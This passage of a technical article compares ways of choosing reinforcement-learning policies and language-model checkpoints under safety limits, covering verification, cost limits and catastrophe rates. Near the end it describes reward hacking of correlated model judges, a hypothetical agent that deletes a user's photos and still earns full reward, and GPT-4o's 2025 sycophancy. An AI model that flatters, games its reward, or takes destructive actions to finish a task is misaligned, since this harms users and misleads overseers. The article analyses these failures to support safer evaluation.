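For each Particle World agent, the researchers also mapped which parts of the input space were provably safe, so that the shield could stay off there. The formal part of the mapping took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a computing cluster. At two hours each, mapping all 5,000 of the robot's candidates one after another would take more than a year. An engineer would probably map only a shortlist, and if the shortlist contains only the policies with the highest mean returns, any safer candidates ranked lower never get checked. Simple yes-or-no checks like those on the Turtlebot are quick enough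 to run on a whole pool, at least for networks that small.

### Measuring how much of the input space is unsafe

A yes-or-no verdict is of little use for choosing a policy if every candidate fails. In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) therefore measured the size of the unsafe part of the input space. They trained a simulated boat to steer around obstacles on moving water, using ten seeds for each algorithm. Their two best algorithms, PER and PEPPO, reached success rates above 95%.

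The researchers selected the most successful models from the three most successful seeds of each algorithm. The text gives ten models per seed, but the results caption gives five. The verifier divided the relevant inputs into small boxes, checked whether the policy obeyed the rule throughout each box, and split any box where the result was inconclusive. The table gives the average percentage of a rule's relevant inputs on which the policy could break that rule.

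| Rule | PER, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 | PEPPO, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle close on the left: do not steer left | 9.3 / 5.3 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Obstacle close on the right: do not steer right | 3.0 / 4.1 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Obstacles close on both sides: go straight | 7.1 / 6.9 / 3.4 | 3.6 / 6.3 / 3.1 |

Under PER, all three seeds produced highly successful policies, but seed 3 was the best on all three rules and had no violations on two of them. An engineer who looked only at success could easily have kept seed 1. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that violation rate and success rate are not necessarily related.

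They describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability that the policy behaves badly. This is correct only if all the inputs covered by the rule are equally likely. Suppose the policy breaks a rule at 1% of those inputs, but that 1% makes up 20% of what the boat encounters in a narrow channel. The policy will then break the rule 20% of the time there. In open water, the same policy might never break it. The engineer can correct for this by recording which inputs occur in service and counting how many fall in the unsafe boxes.

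Measuring the unsafe region exactly can be slow, but approximations are often good enough for a ranking. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark. A method that relies partly on random sampling took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%.

### A policy that fails from one start in eight million

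König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verified whole episodes instead of single decisions. In their main task, CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns one point per step, and the episode ends when the pole tips more than 12°, the cart leaves the track or 500 steps have passed. A policy that fails therefore loses all the points it could still have earned, and the reward accounts for everything the safety rule covers.

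The policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing the cart's position, the pole's angle and their speeds with fixed thresholds. The verifier starts with a box containing all possible start states and cuts it into pieces wherever the tree's action changes. It then moves each piece forward one step and repeats this until a piece reaches an unsafe state or the time limit.

The researchers trained 21 policies with VIPER, which turns a neural network into a tree, and 32 with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly. From each group, they selected three with a mean return of at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. The verifier could not prove any of these six safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. It proved all six safe for ten steps, as far as earlier work on such trees had checked.

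For two of the six, König and colleagues found real episodes in which the policy failed before step 200. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly drawn starts. An evaluation of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a start. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

At this failure rate, the wheeled robot would crash about once in 114 years if it made 200 crossings a day. Most engineers would accept that for a warehouse robot, though perhaps not for a million robots or for a failure that could kill many people. The verifier would return "unsafe" for this policy, the same result it would return for a policy that crashes every day.

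The verdicts on the other four policies may be false alarms, because the boxes are slightly too large. The median excess is at most 0.02% of a box's width after one step, but it builds up over dozens of steps. For a separate set of policies, the researchers took the part of the start box that had led to the first violation and split it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe for longer than the original. False alarms were rare on their second task, in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. In that task, 98.6% of the start regions without a proof contained a real episode that missed the goal.

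### Whether winners are riskier than losers

The evidence so far supports the weaker claim, that a high success rate or mean return does not rule out an unsafe policy. Testing the stronger claim requires comparing the selected policies with those an engineer would have rejected. Few of these studies do this directly, but some of their results allow a rough comparison.

Among the five Particle World agents of Corsi and colleagues, the more successful ones tended to collide less. The rank correlation between a high success rate and a low collision rate is 0.4. Four of the agents rank in the same order on both measures, and the exception, seed 239, had the lowest success rate but the second-lowest collision rate. With only five agents, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. All five were also winners, so they are weak evidence about the other agents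 in the pool.

The VIPER trees of König and colleagues allow a comparison with policies that would not have been selected. The researchers sampled 100 million start states to look for real failures before step 200, and found some for 20 of the 21 trees. By elimination, the tree with no known failure was one of the three with the highest returns. This would happen one time in seven if return were unrelated to safety, so it is weak evidence against the stronger claim.

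The evidence also comes from a task where return and safety are almost the same thing. Dropping the pole early in CartPole lowers the return, so selecting for high mean return removes policies that do it often. The same selection may not remove unsafe policies for a robot that is also rewarded for speed.

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) measured safety separately from return. They trained CartPole policies on data from safe controllers and counted an episode as unsafe if the pole ever tilted more than 9°, although the episode continues until 12°. A policy can therefore earn the full 500 points even if the pole repeatedly swings to 11°.

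The researchers saved results every 100 training episodes, grouped the checkpoints by return, and compared their own learning method with several established ones within each group. Their method had a lower share of unsafe episodes than the others in most groups. Near a return of 500, it had the lowest share in almost every setting they tried. Mean return cannot distinguish between the policies near 500, because they all earn close to the maximum.

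In the same experiment, the largest pole angle tended to be smaller at higher returns for all the methods, which is the opposite of what the stronger claim predicts. But this is partly due to how the task is defined. If an episode ends early because the pole fell, its largest angle must have exceeded 12°, so checkpoints with low returns will usually have large angles.

One exception was CQL, a method that is cautious about actions missing from its training data. In some settings it kept the pole angle low but earned poor returns, presumably because the cart often rolled off the track with the pole still upright. Lim and colleagues found that their own method was also safe but overly conservative in two settings, with low returns. An engineer who selected by mean return would have rejected these policies in favour of ones that tilted the pole further, but the rejected policies were also worse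 at the task.

Another way to look for a conflict is to make a policy safer and see how its return changes. König and colleagues did this by retraining policies from states shortly before a failure that the verifier had found. On CartPole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the mean return fell from 496 to 423. The researchers think a likely reason for the drop is that the retraining episodes stopped at step 200 while the return counted all 500 steps, so the added safety may not have caused it. Ordinary retraining with the same time limit also lowered the return, though only to 477.

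In the valley task, they retrained the policies from the start states for which the proof had failed. This produced a provably successful policy in 53 of 60 runs, and the mean return rose from 84 to 92. This result was also to be expected, because the rule required the car to reach the goal and the car was already rewarded for reaching it. Neither task includes a more dangerous shortcut that yields a higher return.

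Such shortcuts can exist in the Turtlebot task of Amir and colleagues, who noticed that some policies took short paths close to obstacles and others took long detours. Without discounting, a detour of 20 steps lowers the return by 0.02, while a collision lowers it by at least 2, so the break-even collision rate is at most about one episode in 100. Below that rate, a policy that takes the short path has a higher expected return than one that takes the detour and never collides.

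However, a policy could pass close to obstacles and still be safe. Two policies obeyed all six rules, and one needed only half as much room as the other before moving forward. PPO generally reached high success rates first and also broke the fewest rules in most categories. This compares PPO with other algorithms, so an engineer choosing among PPO seeds would still need to know whether the seeds that learn faster also break fewer rules.

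A correlation across a whole pool would not settle that question, because barely trained policies earn little and crash often, and they alone can produce a correlation. The comparison has to be among the top few policies, as with the rankings of Echevarrieta and colleagues, because the highest returns there could still belong to robots that take risky shortcuts.

The policies of Amir and colleagues would suit such a test, because all 780 had passed a high success threshold and the researchers have published them. Of the 260 PPO policies, 24 broke none of the three collision rules. Someone could run all 260 on the same large set of arenas and see whether those 24 rank higher or lower in mean return than the other 236. The same episodes would also show how often each policy collides, which the verifier cannot measure.

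## Selecting under a cost limit

The cost of an episode is usually the number of steps on which the agent broke a safety rule, for example by touching an obstacle. If the simulator records cost separately from reward, an engineer can select on both. Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning state the goal as

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy π has expected return J_R(π) and expected cost per episode J_C(π), and the designer sets a cost limit d. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, call a policy feasible if J_C(π) is at most d. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest expected return.

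The limit replaces the crash penalty. Instead of deciding how much return a collision should cost, the designer decides how many collisions to accept, and training looks for the penalty that keeps the policy at that number. In the Lagrangian method, the learning algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and updates λ after each round:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (measured mean cost − d)

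With a small step size η, the penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks once it doesn't. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOLag, which combines this method with PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It met the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations. A version of PPO that subtracted the cost from the reward at a fixed rate met it in 12.

Someone still has to choose the cost limit d. Tomilin and colleagues used 25. PPOLag lost much more reward when they lowered the limit to 15 than it gained when they raised it to 35.

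### Rules for keeping one policy

With both numbers in hand, an engineer can still ignore the cost and keep the highest mean return. The constrained formulation suggests another rule:

kept policy = the c with the highest score(c) among candidates whose measured mean cost is at most d

This rule compares a noisy estimate of cost with a sharp limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot has a cost of 100 in 30% of its episodes and 0 in the rest, so its expected cost is 30. It passes a five-episode test if at most one episode has a cost of 100, which happens 53% of the time. It still passes a 50-episode test 22% of the time. If the pool contains ten such robots with higher returns than the feasible ones, at least one will almost certainly pass a five-episode test, and the engineer will keep one that does. The winner's curse then applies to cost as well, because the kept robot has a measured cost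 of at most 20 and a true cost of 30.

Selecting with a stricter limit than the one required in service reduces the problem. At a limit of 15, the same robot passes only if none of its five episodes is bad, which happens 17% of the time.

The engineer could also keep the last policy, as Tomilin and colleagues do for their benchmark results. This avoids choosing a checkpoint for its lucky score, but the cost may by chance be high or low when training stops. In *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained five policies with the same settings on FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack with barriers, under a cost limit of 25. In the final round of training, seed 123 had a mean cost of 36 and seed 456 had 22, so only seed 456 met the limit. Averaged over the last ten rounds, seed 123 had 22 and seed 456 had 33, so only seed 123 met it.

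Costs recorded during training can also be far too low. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, Tetteh and Fleming's PPOLag policies finished training with average costs of 30, 40 and 41 on the easy, medium and hard levels, but averaged 81, 176 and 150 in a separate evaluation. Training used randomly varied actions and random traffic, whereas the evaluation used deterministic actions and fixed traffic. The training costs made these policies look much closer to the limit than they were.

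### How an average limit allows rare disasters

Suppose one robot brushes a wall for one step in every episode, at a cost of 1. Another hits nothing in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other episode it crashes through a row of shelves for 100 steps, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so any limit on expected cost accepts both or rejects both, however many episodes the engineer runs.

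The second robot usually looks safer in a short evaluation, because it has a 90% chance of finishing ten episodes with a mean cost of 0, while the first robot always has a mean cost of 1. An engineer who set a cautious limit of 0.5 would reject the robot that brushes walls and usually accept the one that destroys shelves.

Markov's inequality shows how much an average limit permits. For a cost that is never negative,

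P(cost of an episode ≥ a) ≤ J_C(π) / a

With a limit of 25 on mean cost, up to a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. A policy reaches that bound if its cost is exactly 100 in one episode out of four and 0 in the others.

Tetteh and Fleming call an episode catastrophic if its cost is above 100, four times their limit of 25. In their main MetaDrive comparison, they evaluated 36 policies for 50 episodes each, and only one had a mean cost under the limit. This PPOLag policy on the medium level had a mean cost of 17, but three of its 50 episodes were catastrophic. The feasible rule would have kept this policy on the medium level and none on the other two levels. An engineer who uses the rule needs to decide in advance what to do if no candidate passes, because it will be tempting to raise the limit.

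One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Over its worst 1% of episodes, the robot that brushes walls has an average cost of 1 and the other has an average cost of 100, so this measure distinguishes them. However, estimating this average takes hundreds of episodes per candidate.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to limits on expected cost for the same reason and requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. An expected cost of zero would guarantee this, since costs cannot cancel out, but a measured mean of zero would not, because an evaluation can miss rare failures.

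### What the highest return would keep

Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, gave researchers a common set of navigation tasks with separate rewards and costs. Its successors include Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and the CRAX benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues. These benchmarks often include an algorithm that ignores costs. Its results give a rough idea of what an engineer would get by selecting for return alone.

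In CRAX, ordinary PPO stayed within the limit in only three of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. In two of those three, it also had the highest reward of any method within the limit, so both selection rules would have chosen the same policy. The limit was too loose to matter on two of the easiest tasks, where no method exceeded it even during training.

The extra return from ignoring cost can be small. Tomilin and colleagues plotted one episode in which a PPO agent drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever the cost is over the limit, went around most of the hazards and reached 31. Selecting by return would keep the PPO agent for two extra goals. In another task, the PPO agent spent the whole episode outside the permitted area.

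These results compare algorithms, but Tetteh and Fleming also published figures for individual policies on the hardest FormulaOne track. They ran 19 trained policies from six methods for 50 episodes each. The table shows which policy each rule would have kept.

| Rule | Policy kept | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over the limit | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return | PPO, seed 123 | 1.54 | 357 | 82% | 78% |
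| Highest return with mean cost up to 25 | PPOLag with an image-based bonus, seed 456 | 0.27 | 16 | 10% | 4% |
| Lowest mean cost | PPOLag with a weighted image-based bonus, seed 789 | 0.08 | 11 | 8% | 4% |

The feasible rule avoids the worst policies, but the policy it selects is still not safe. Seven of the 19 policies had a mean cost under the limit of 25, and all seven had at least one catastrophe in their 50 episodes. Another policy had twice the return of the selected one and exceeded the limit by only 0.9, a difference too small to measure reliably in 50 episodes.

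The three PPO runs differ only in their seed, so they provide a small test of the claim that selecting by return favours risk. The run with the highest return also had the highest cost and the most catastrophes, and the run with the lowest return had the lowest cost and the fewest catastrophes. With three runs, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

None of the 19 policies would be worth deploying, because none completed even the first of the track's seven stages in any episode. Across the six methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to average distance travelled, with a correlation of 0.98. The cars that moved most therefore earned the highest returns, but they also hit the most barriers.

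### Catastrophe rates from 0% to 48% with the same settings

An experiment in MetaDrive shows how much performance depends on which seed an engineer keeps. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description, could help a car avoid collisions. They added a bonus based on CLIP's scores to the reward and trained two independent sets of policies with this reward and identical settings. They evaluated each policy for 50 episodes.

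| Level | Policies | Lowest catastrophe rate | Average | Highest catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 8% | 28% | 50% |
| Medium | 10 | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| Hard | 15 | 0% | 22% | 48% |

If the episodes were independent, chance variation in a sample of 50 would account for at most about a fifth of the variance on the hard level, so most of the spread comes from real differences between the policies. An engineer who trains one car with this method and expects a catastrophe rate of 22% could get a car that fails in nearly half its drives.

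On the hard level, the seed affected the catastrophe rate more than the method did. In the main comparison, PPOLag had an average catastrophe rate of 31.6% without the CLIP bonus and 19.4% with it. This 12-point gap is about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst policies trained with the bonus. The two sets of runs with identical settings also differed by eight points on average.

Keeping the best of the 15 policies is clearly better than keeping one at random, but its 0% catastrophe rate was also the basis for choosing it, so that figure may understate the true rate. Even ignoring this selection effect, 50 episodes without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of about one in 17 drives. The evaluation also used road layouts from the training pool, so the cars could do worse on unfamiliar roads.

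The engineer has to keep the file with the trained weights, because the seed number alone may not recreate the policy. Four seed numbers appeared in both sets of runs on the hard level, and their combined catastrophe rate differed by 11.5 points between the two sets.

The MetaDrive results are also evidence against the claim that selecting for high return favours risky policies. Across the 36 policies in the main comparison, mean return and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995, so the policy with the highest return would almost certainly have been among those with the lowest cost. Return fell by about five points for each additional unit of cost, which suggests that the reward already penalised the collisions counted in the cost.

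But a low cost can also mean that the car hardly drives. On the hard level, 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. Most of these episodes came from two seeds, and Tetteh and Fleming suspect that passive driving explains part of the bonus's apparent benefit. The average return with the bonus was −468, so a car that stayed near its starting point and earned about zero would beat the average policy on both return and cost. An engineer would need to measure how far the cars get along their routes to detect passive driving.

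### Ten episodes to choose a checkpoint and 1,000 to test it

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, used far more episodes to test policies than to choose them. They trained ten seeds with each method and chose one checkpoint from each seed, using ten episodes per evaluation. They then ran each chosen checkpoint for another 1,000 episodes, which gave 10,000 test episodes per method.

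Both tasks reward the agent for following a path that breaks the safety rule. In the first, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane, but the path goes as far as 2.5 metres from the centre. In the second, a drone must stay below 3 metres while following a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres. A policy that followed either path perfectly would earn the best possible tracking reward and break the rule in every episode.

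The researchers compared their own method, PS2-RL, with several others. One subtracts 1 from the reward for each unsafe step, and another subtracts 1,000. SAC-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) were trained with the limit on expected cost set to zero. Model predictive shielding (MPS) switches to a recovery policy if an action would take the vehicle somewhere it could not safely recover from. CBF-RL corrects actions with a formula that keeps the vehicle away from the boundary. An episode counts as safe only if the agent never breaks the rule.

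| Method | Lane: safe episodes, all seeds | Lane: worst seed | Lane: largest violation | Drone: safe episodes, all seeds | Drone: worst seed | Drone: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0% | 8.12 m | 47.3% | 0% | 0.62 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 100% | none | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 0% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
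| MPS | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.67 m | 100% | 100% | none |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 100% | none | 100% | 100% | none |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 100% | none | 100% | 100% | none |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 100% | none | 100% | 100% | none |

CPO was safe in 70% of its drone episodes overall, but one of its ten seeds had no safe episodes in 1,000. Yun and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the seeds so that a few extreme ones don't distort the result. For CPO on the drone task, it was 83%. The interquartile mean is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it leaves out the worst seeds, which an engineer choosing one policy should worry about.

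Average violations hide just as much, since the worst violation can be far larger than the average. CPO's largest violation in a lane episode averaged 7 metres, but the worst was 77 metres. For MPS, the average was 4 millimetres and the worst was 67 centimetres. The safety rate alone is not enough either, because it treats a drone that rises 4 millimetres too high the same as a vehicle that is 77 metres outside its lane.

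Ten episodes are enough to identify the worst seeds but not to detect occasional failures. A single episode would reveal a policy that is never safe. If such a policy was the checkpoint kept for a seed, either the choice ignored violations or every checkpoint in that run had them. An MPS policy with the method's average safety rate in the lane fails about once in 45 episodes, so it has an 80% chance of completing ten without a violation. The worst MPS seed, which had about 32 violations in 1,000 episodes, still has a 72% chance.

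The 1,000 test episodes can't rule out rare failures. The penalty of 1,000 and PS2-RL both have perfect records in the lane, but by the rule of three, each seed of the penalty method could still fail in up to 0.3% of episodes, or more than once every two days at 200 crossings a day. That record is the only evidence that the penalty method is safe, whereas PS2-RL also has a mathematical proof of safety, which holds if the model of the vehicle's motion is correct.

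PS2-RL gets this guarantee from a shielding layer. At each step, the layer simulates a backup policy that steers the vehicle towards a small region known to be safe. It then finds the permitted action closest to the network's output. An action is permitted only if the backup would still work afterwards. The guarantee holds for any network output, so it covers every seed and checkpoint.

That makes selecting by return much less dangerous, because the pool no longer contains policies that break the rule. Oh and colleagues proved that such a layer need not lower the best return achievable by a safe policy, provided it steps in only when an action would make a later failure possible. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, the choice of safe method greatly affected performance. Among methods with no violations in the lane, the typical sideways tracking error ranged from 0.53 metres for PS2-RL with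 a learned backup to 1.75 metres for CBF-RL.

The engineer must deploy the layer along with the network. When Yun and colleagues switched it off for their best-tracking drone policy, the drone broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. Even with the layer on, a drone that flew into the ground would count as safe, because the task has no rule about the ground.

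## Selecting checkpoints of language-model agents

Engineers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and they choose among the results in much the same way. A language-model agent works on a task by repeatedly writing commands and reading their output. The policy is the model, which maps the text so far to the next piece of text. An episode is one attempt at a task, and a candidate is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. At the end of the attempt, a program or another model checks the result and often gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With these rewards, the mean return over a set of validation tasks is the success rate.

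The pool of candidates is usually much smaller than the wheeled robot's 5,000. Training a large model is expensive, so projects train few seeds, sometimes only one, and choose mainly among the checkpoints of a single run.

### How recent projects choose a checkpoint

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, trained agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They used two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two collections of tasks. At intervals during training, they ran the current model on 54 to 65 validation tasks and kept the checkpoint with the highest success rate. The starting model had solved each of these tasks in one, two or three of four attempts. If a checkpoint solves about half of them, its measured success rate from a single attempt at each of 54 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the ranking of similar checkpoints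 depends largely on luck.

The researchers tested the chosen checkpoints on a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench. In one setting, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 15.3% of the tasks before reinforcement learning. They compared their own method with five established ones, four of which produced a selected checkpoint that solved fewer tasks, between 10.8% and 13.1%. A checkpoint could improve on the validation tasks and still get worse elsewhere, because those tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. Training episodes in this setting also stopped after 10 steps, whereas the benchmark allowed 56.

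Li and colleagues report a standard deviation with each score, often below one point. They explain that it measures variation between repeated tests of one checkpoint, not between training runs, which can differ by much more. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small shopping agent with three seeds. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 8.7 points between seeds under their baseline method, compared with 1.2 under their own method. They report a single run for their largest model.

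For each method, Ma and colleagues report the success rate of the best checkpoint and the average over ten consecutive checkpoints. They start with the last ten and move the window back one checkpoint at a time while its final score is more than 2% below the mean of the other nine. The average leaves out a collapse at the end of training, so it also slightly overstates performance.

The table shows some of their results. GRPO is a common algorithm that scores several attempts at the same task against one another. In RePro, the researchers' own method, the agent reviews its progress after each attempt. The format-penalty method is a simpler variant.

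| Task | Method | Best checkpoint | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, 7B model | GRPO | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Online shopping, 7B model | RePro | 84.4% | 80.5% |
| Household tasks, 7B model | Format penalty | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| Household tasks, 7B model | RePro | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Box-pushing puzzles, 4B model | Format penalty | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| Box-pushing puzzles, 4B model | RePro | 88.3% | 81.6% |

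The two scores rank the methods differently on both the household tasks and the puzzles. Part of each gap between the two scores is selection bias. With 256 test tasks and a true success rate of 80%, the highest of ten equally good checkpoints would score about four points above their average by luck alone, if the errors were independent. RePro's gaps in online shopping are four to six points across the three model sizes. GRPO's nine-point gap is too large to come from this kind of luck alone, so its checkpoints probably differed in quality.

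*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* notes that most work on training language models with checkable rewards does not say how checkpoints were selected. The paper recomputes its results under several rules, including one that picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark. That rule raises the scores by only half a point on average, but the scores can then come from up to three different checkpoints, and a user can deploy only one at a time.

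Some projects do separate selection from testing. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six checkpoints, including the model before training, on a development set of 150 examples and fixed its choice before running the final test on 945 others. *PragReST* (2026) saves a checkpoint at every update and scores each on the same held-out questions. If two checkpoints tie, it keeps the later one, which it calls the more conservative choice because that model has had more training. This argument is doubtful for safety, since Uesato and colleagues found that the reliability of their humanoids rose and fell during training.

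### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose an agent has to turn a log file into a summary table. The disk is nearly full, so it deletes a folder of somebody's photographs and then writes a correct table. The checking program finds no errors in the table and gives a reward of 1. Another agent that frees space by compressing the log file also gets a reward of 1.

Suppose a careful checkpoint solves 80 of 100 tasks and a careless one solves 82, two of them only because it deleted other people's files to make room. Selecting by success rate keeps the careless checkpoint. Running more tasks would not help, because the score does not account for deletions, just as the maze reward did not account for collisions with walls.

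The checks in terminal tasks can miss many such side effects. Li and colleagues traced which files, network ports and processes the checking program inspected in 51 reference solutions from Terminal-Bench. In the median solution, 57% of the commands could be traced to something the program inspected. Among the 18 solutions with at least five commands, the median was 18%. Most of the remaining commands are presumably harmless, such as listing a directory, but a harmful one would not change the agent's reward.

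Training can make this worse because GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If an attempt that includes the deletion succeeds while others at the same task fail, GRPO makes the deletion more likely. Li and colleagues' method gives more credit to commands that contributed to the inspected files, but at best it would leave the deletion unrewarded, because it never penalises a step in an attempt that did better than average.

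Engineers can instead record unsafe outcomes separately. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) does this while training a guard, a separate model that oversees an agent whose own weights stay fixed. At the best checkpoint, the agent completed 84.3% of validation tasks, but only 81.3% safely. A plain success rate would therefore have included unsafe completions, about one in every 28.

The checkpoint with the highest success rate also had the lowest reported rate of unsafe outcomes, at 6.6%. Later checkpoints were both less successful and less safe. Selecting by success rate would therefore have kept the safest guard in this run, contrary to the claim that it favours risk. But this is one run, and the candidates were guards rather than agents.

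An average over several safety tests can also hide a failure. *RePolicy* (2026) trained a model to detect unsafe behaviour by agents. Reinforcement learning raised the model's overall score from 87.0 to 88.2 and improved its scores on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, OpenAgentSafety, its score fell from 72.2 to 62.8. An engineer who kept the checkpoint with the higher average would get a worse detector for the kinds of situation this benchmark covers.

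*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains robot models by imitation to stop carrying out certain tasks while remaining able to do others. Its rule for selecting checkpoints puts safety first. A checkpoint qualifies if it succeeds at no more than 10% of the tasks it should stop, and if its success on the rest has fallen by no more than ten percentage points. The rule selects the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success on the permitted tasks.

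If no checkpoint qualifies, the rule first drops the requirement on permitted tasks. If every checkpoint still fails the safety requirement, the rule selects the one with the lowest success on the forbidden tasks. It therefore always returns a checkpoint, even though for a dangerous task the right decision may be to keep none.

### Choosing by the most uncertain questions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose replacing the mean over all tasks with a mean over the hardest ones. They measure difficulty by how uncertain the model is about its own answers. For an answer of T tokens, which are words or parts of words, the uncertainty is

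U = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token it produced. An answer made of tokens with probability 0.9 has an uncertainty of about 0.1, and one made of tokens with probability 0.5 has about 0.7.

To score a checkpoint, the method takes all the questions from the preceding training steps and averages the uncertainty of the model's eight answers to each question. It then computes the mean reward on the most uncertain few per cent of the questions. The training software has already recorded the rewards and probabilities, so the method, like the "train" rule, needs no extra episodes. Also like that rule, it combines results from several versions of the policy.

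The researchers tested it on three small models with at most about a billion parameters, each trained on three sets of maths problems with three seeds. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints. Each step used eight questions, so the top 3% of a 100-step window is 24 questions.

They then compared the selected checkpoints on four maths benchmarks, which gives 36 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. The new rule had the best or joint-best result in 20 of them. Averaged over all 36, its checkpoints solved 19.9% of problems, compared with 18.7% for the last checkpoint, 18.5% for the one with the highest validation reward and 18.4% for the one with the highest training reward.

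The rule's gain over the last checkpoint is a little over one percentage point. The larger gains come mostly from AMC 2023, a set of about 50 competition problems, where four points means roughly two more problems solved. The researchers used one of the four benchmarks to choose how many questions to keep, which favours their rule, but without that benchmark the gain is still about one point.

More surprisingly, validation did no better than keeping the last checkpoint, though Echevarrieta and colleagues found it clearly better in simulated control. Nguyen and colleagues drew their validation questions from the same sources as the training data, but the benchmarks were mostly harder. As with the terminal agents, a good score on familiar tasks may be a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones.

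The method targets hard problems, and the experiment did not test for catastrophic actions. A model can be quite certain about a harmful command. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token of the command that deletes the photographs, that task will probably not be among the most uncertain 3%. Even if it is, the reward will still be 1 despite the deletion. Selecting episodes by their predicted risk of harm, as Uesato and colleagues did, would suit a safety test better, provided that the evaluation records the harm.

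### When users or other models supply the score

No program can check whether advice is kind or an essay is good, so developers often use other language models as judges. An obvious safeguard is to average several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how little this helps if the judges make similar mistakes. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

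σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², about the same as with 1.7 independent judges. Even with infinitely many judges, it would not drop below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share, because the judges can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

Their results concern choosing the best of several responses to one prompt, but a similar problem arises in choosing checkpoints. If every judge gives flattering responses higher scores, a checkpoint that flatters gains on every task where flattery is possible.

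Something similar happened with human users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company decided to release the update.

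OpenAI had tested several changes to the training separately, and each had looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained with all of them did well in offline evaluations, and users seemed to like it in a small A/B test. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh this impression against the good evaluation and A/B results, and it decided to release the model.

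OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model update is the clearest published case in which the selection score probably favoured the flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and its A/B tests count the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update used as a reward. A more flattering candidate could therefore do better both in training and in the test that decided its release. But OpenAI did not publish how less sycophantic candidates scored, so nobody outside the company can check this. The flaw was common enough for the company to notice within days, so the problem was a score that measured the wrong thing rather than a rare failure that a small test missed.

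OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. In effect, this makes acceptable behaviour a requirement for release rather than one score averaged with others.

### Measuring rare behaviour before release

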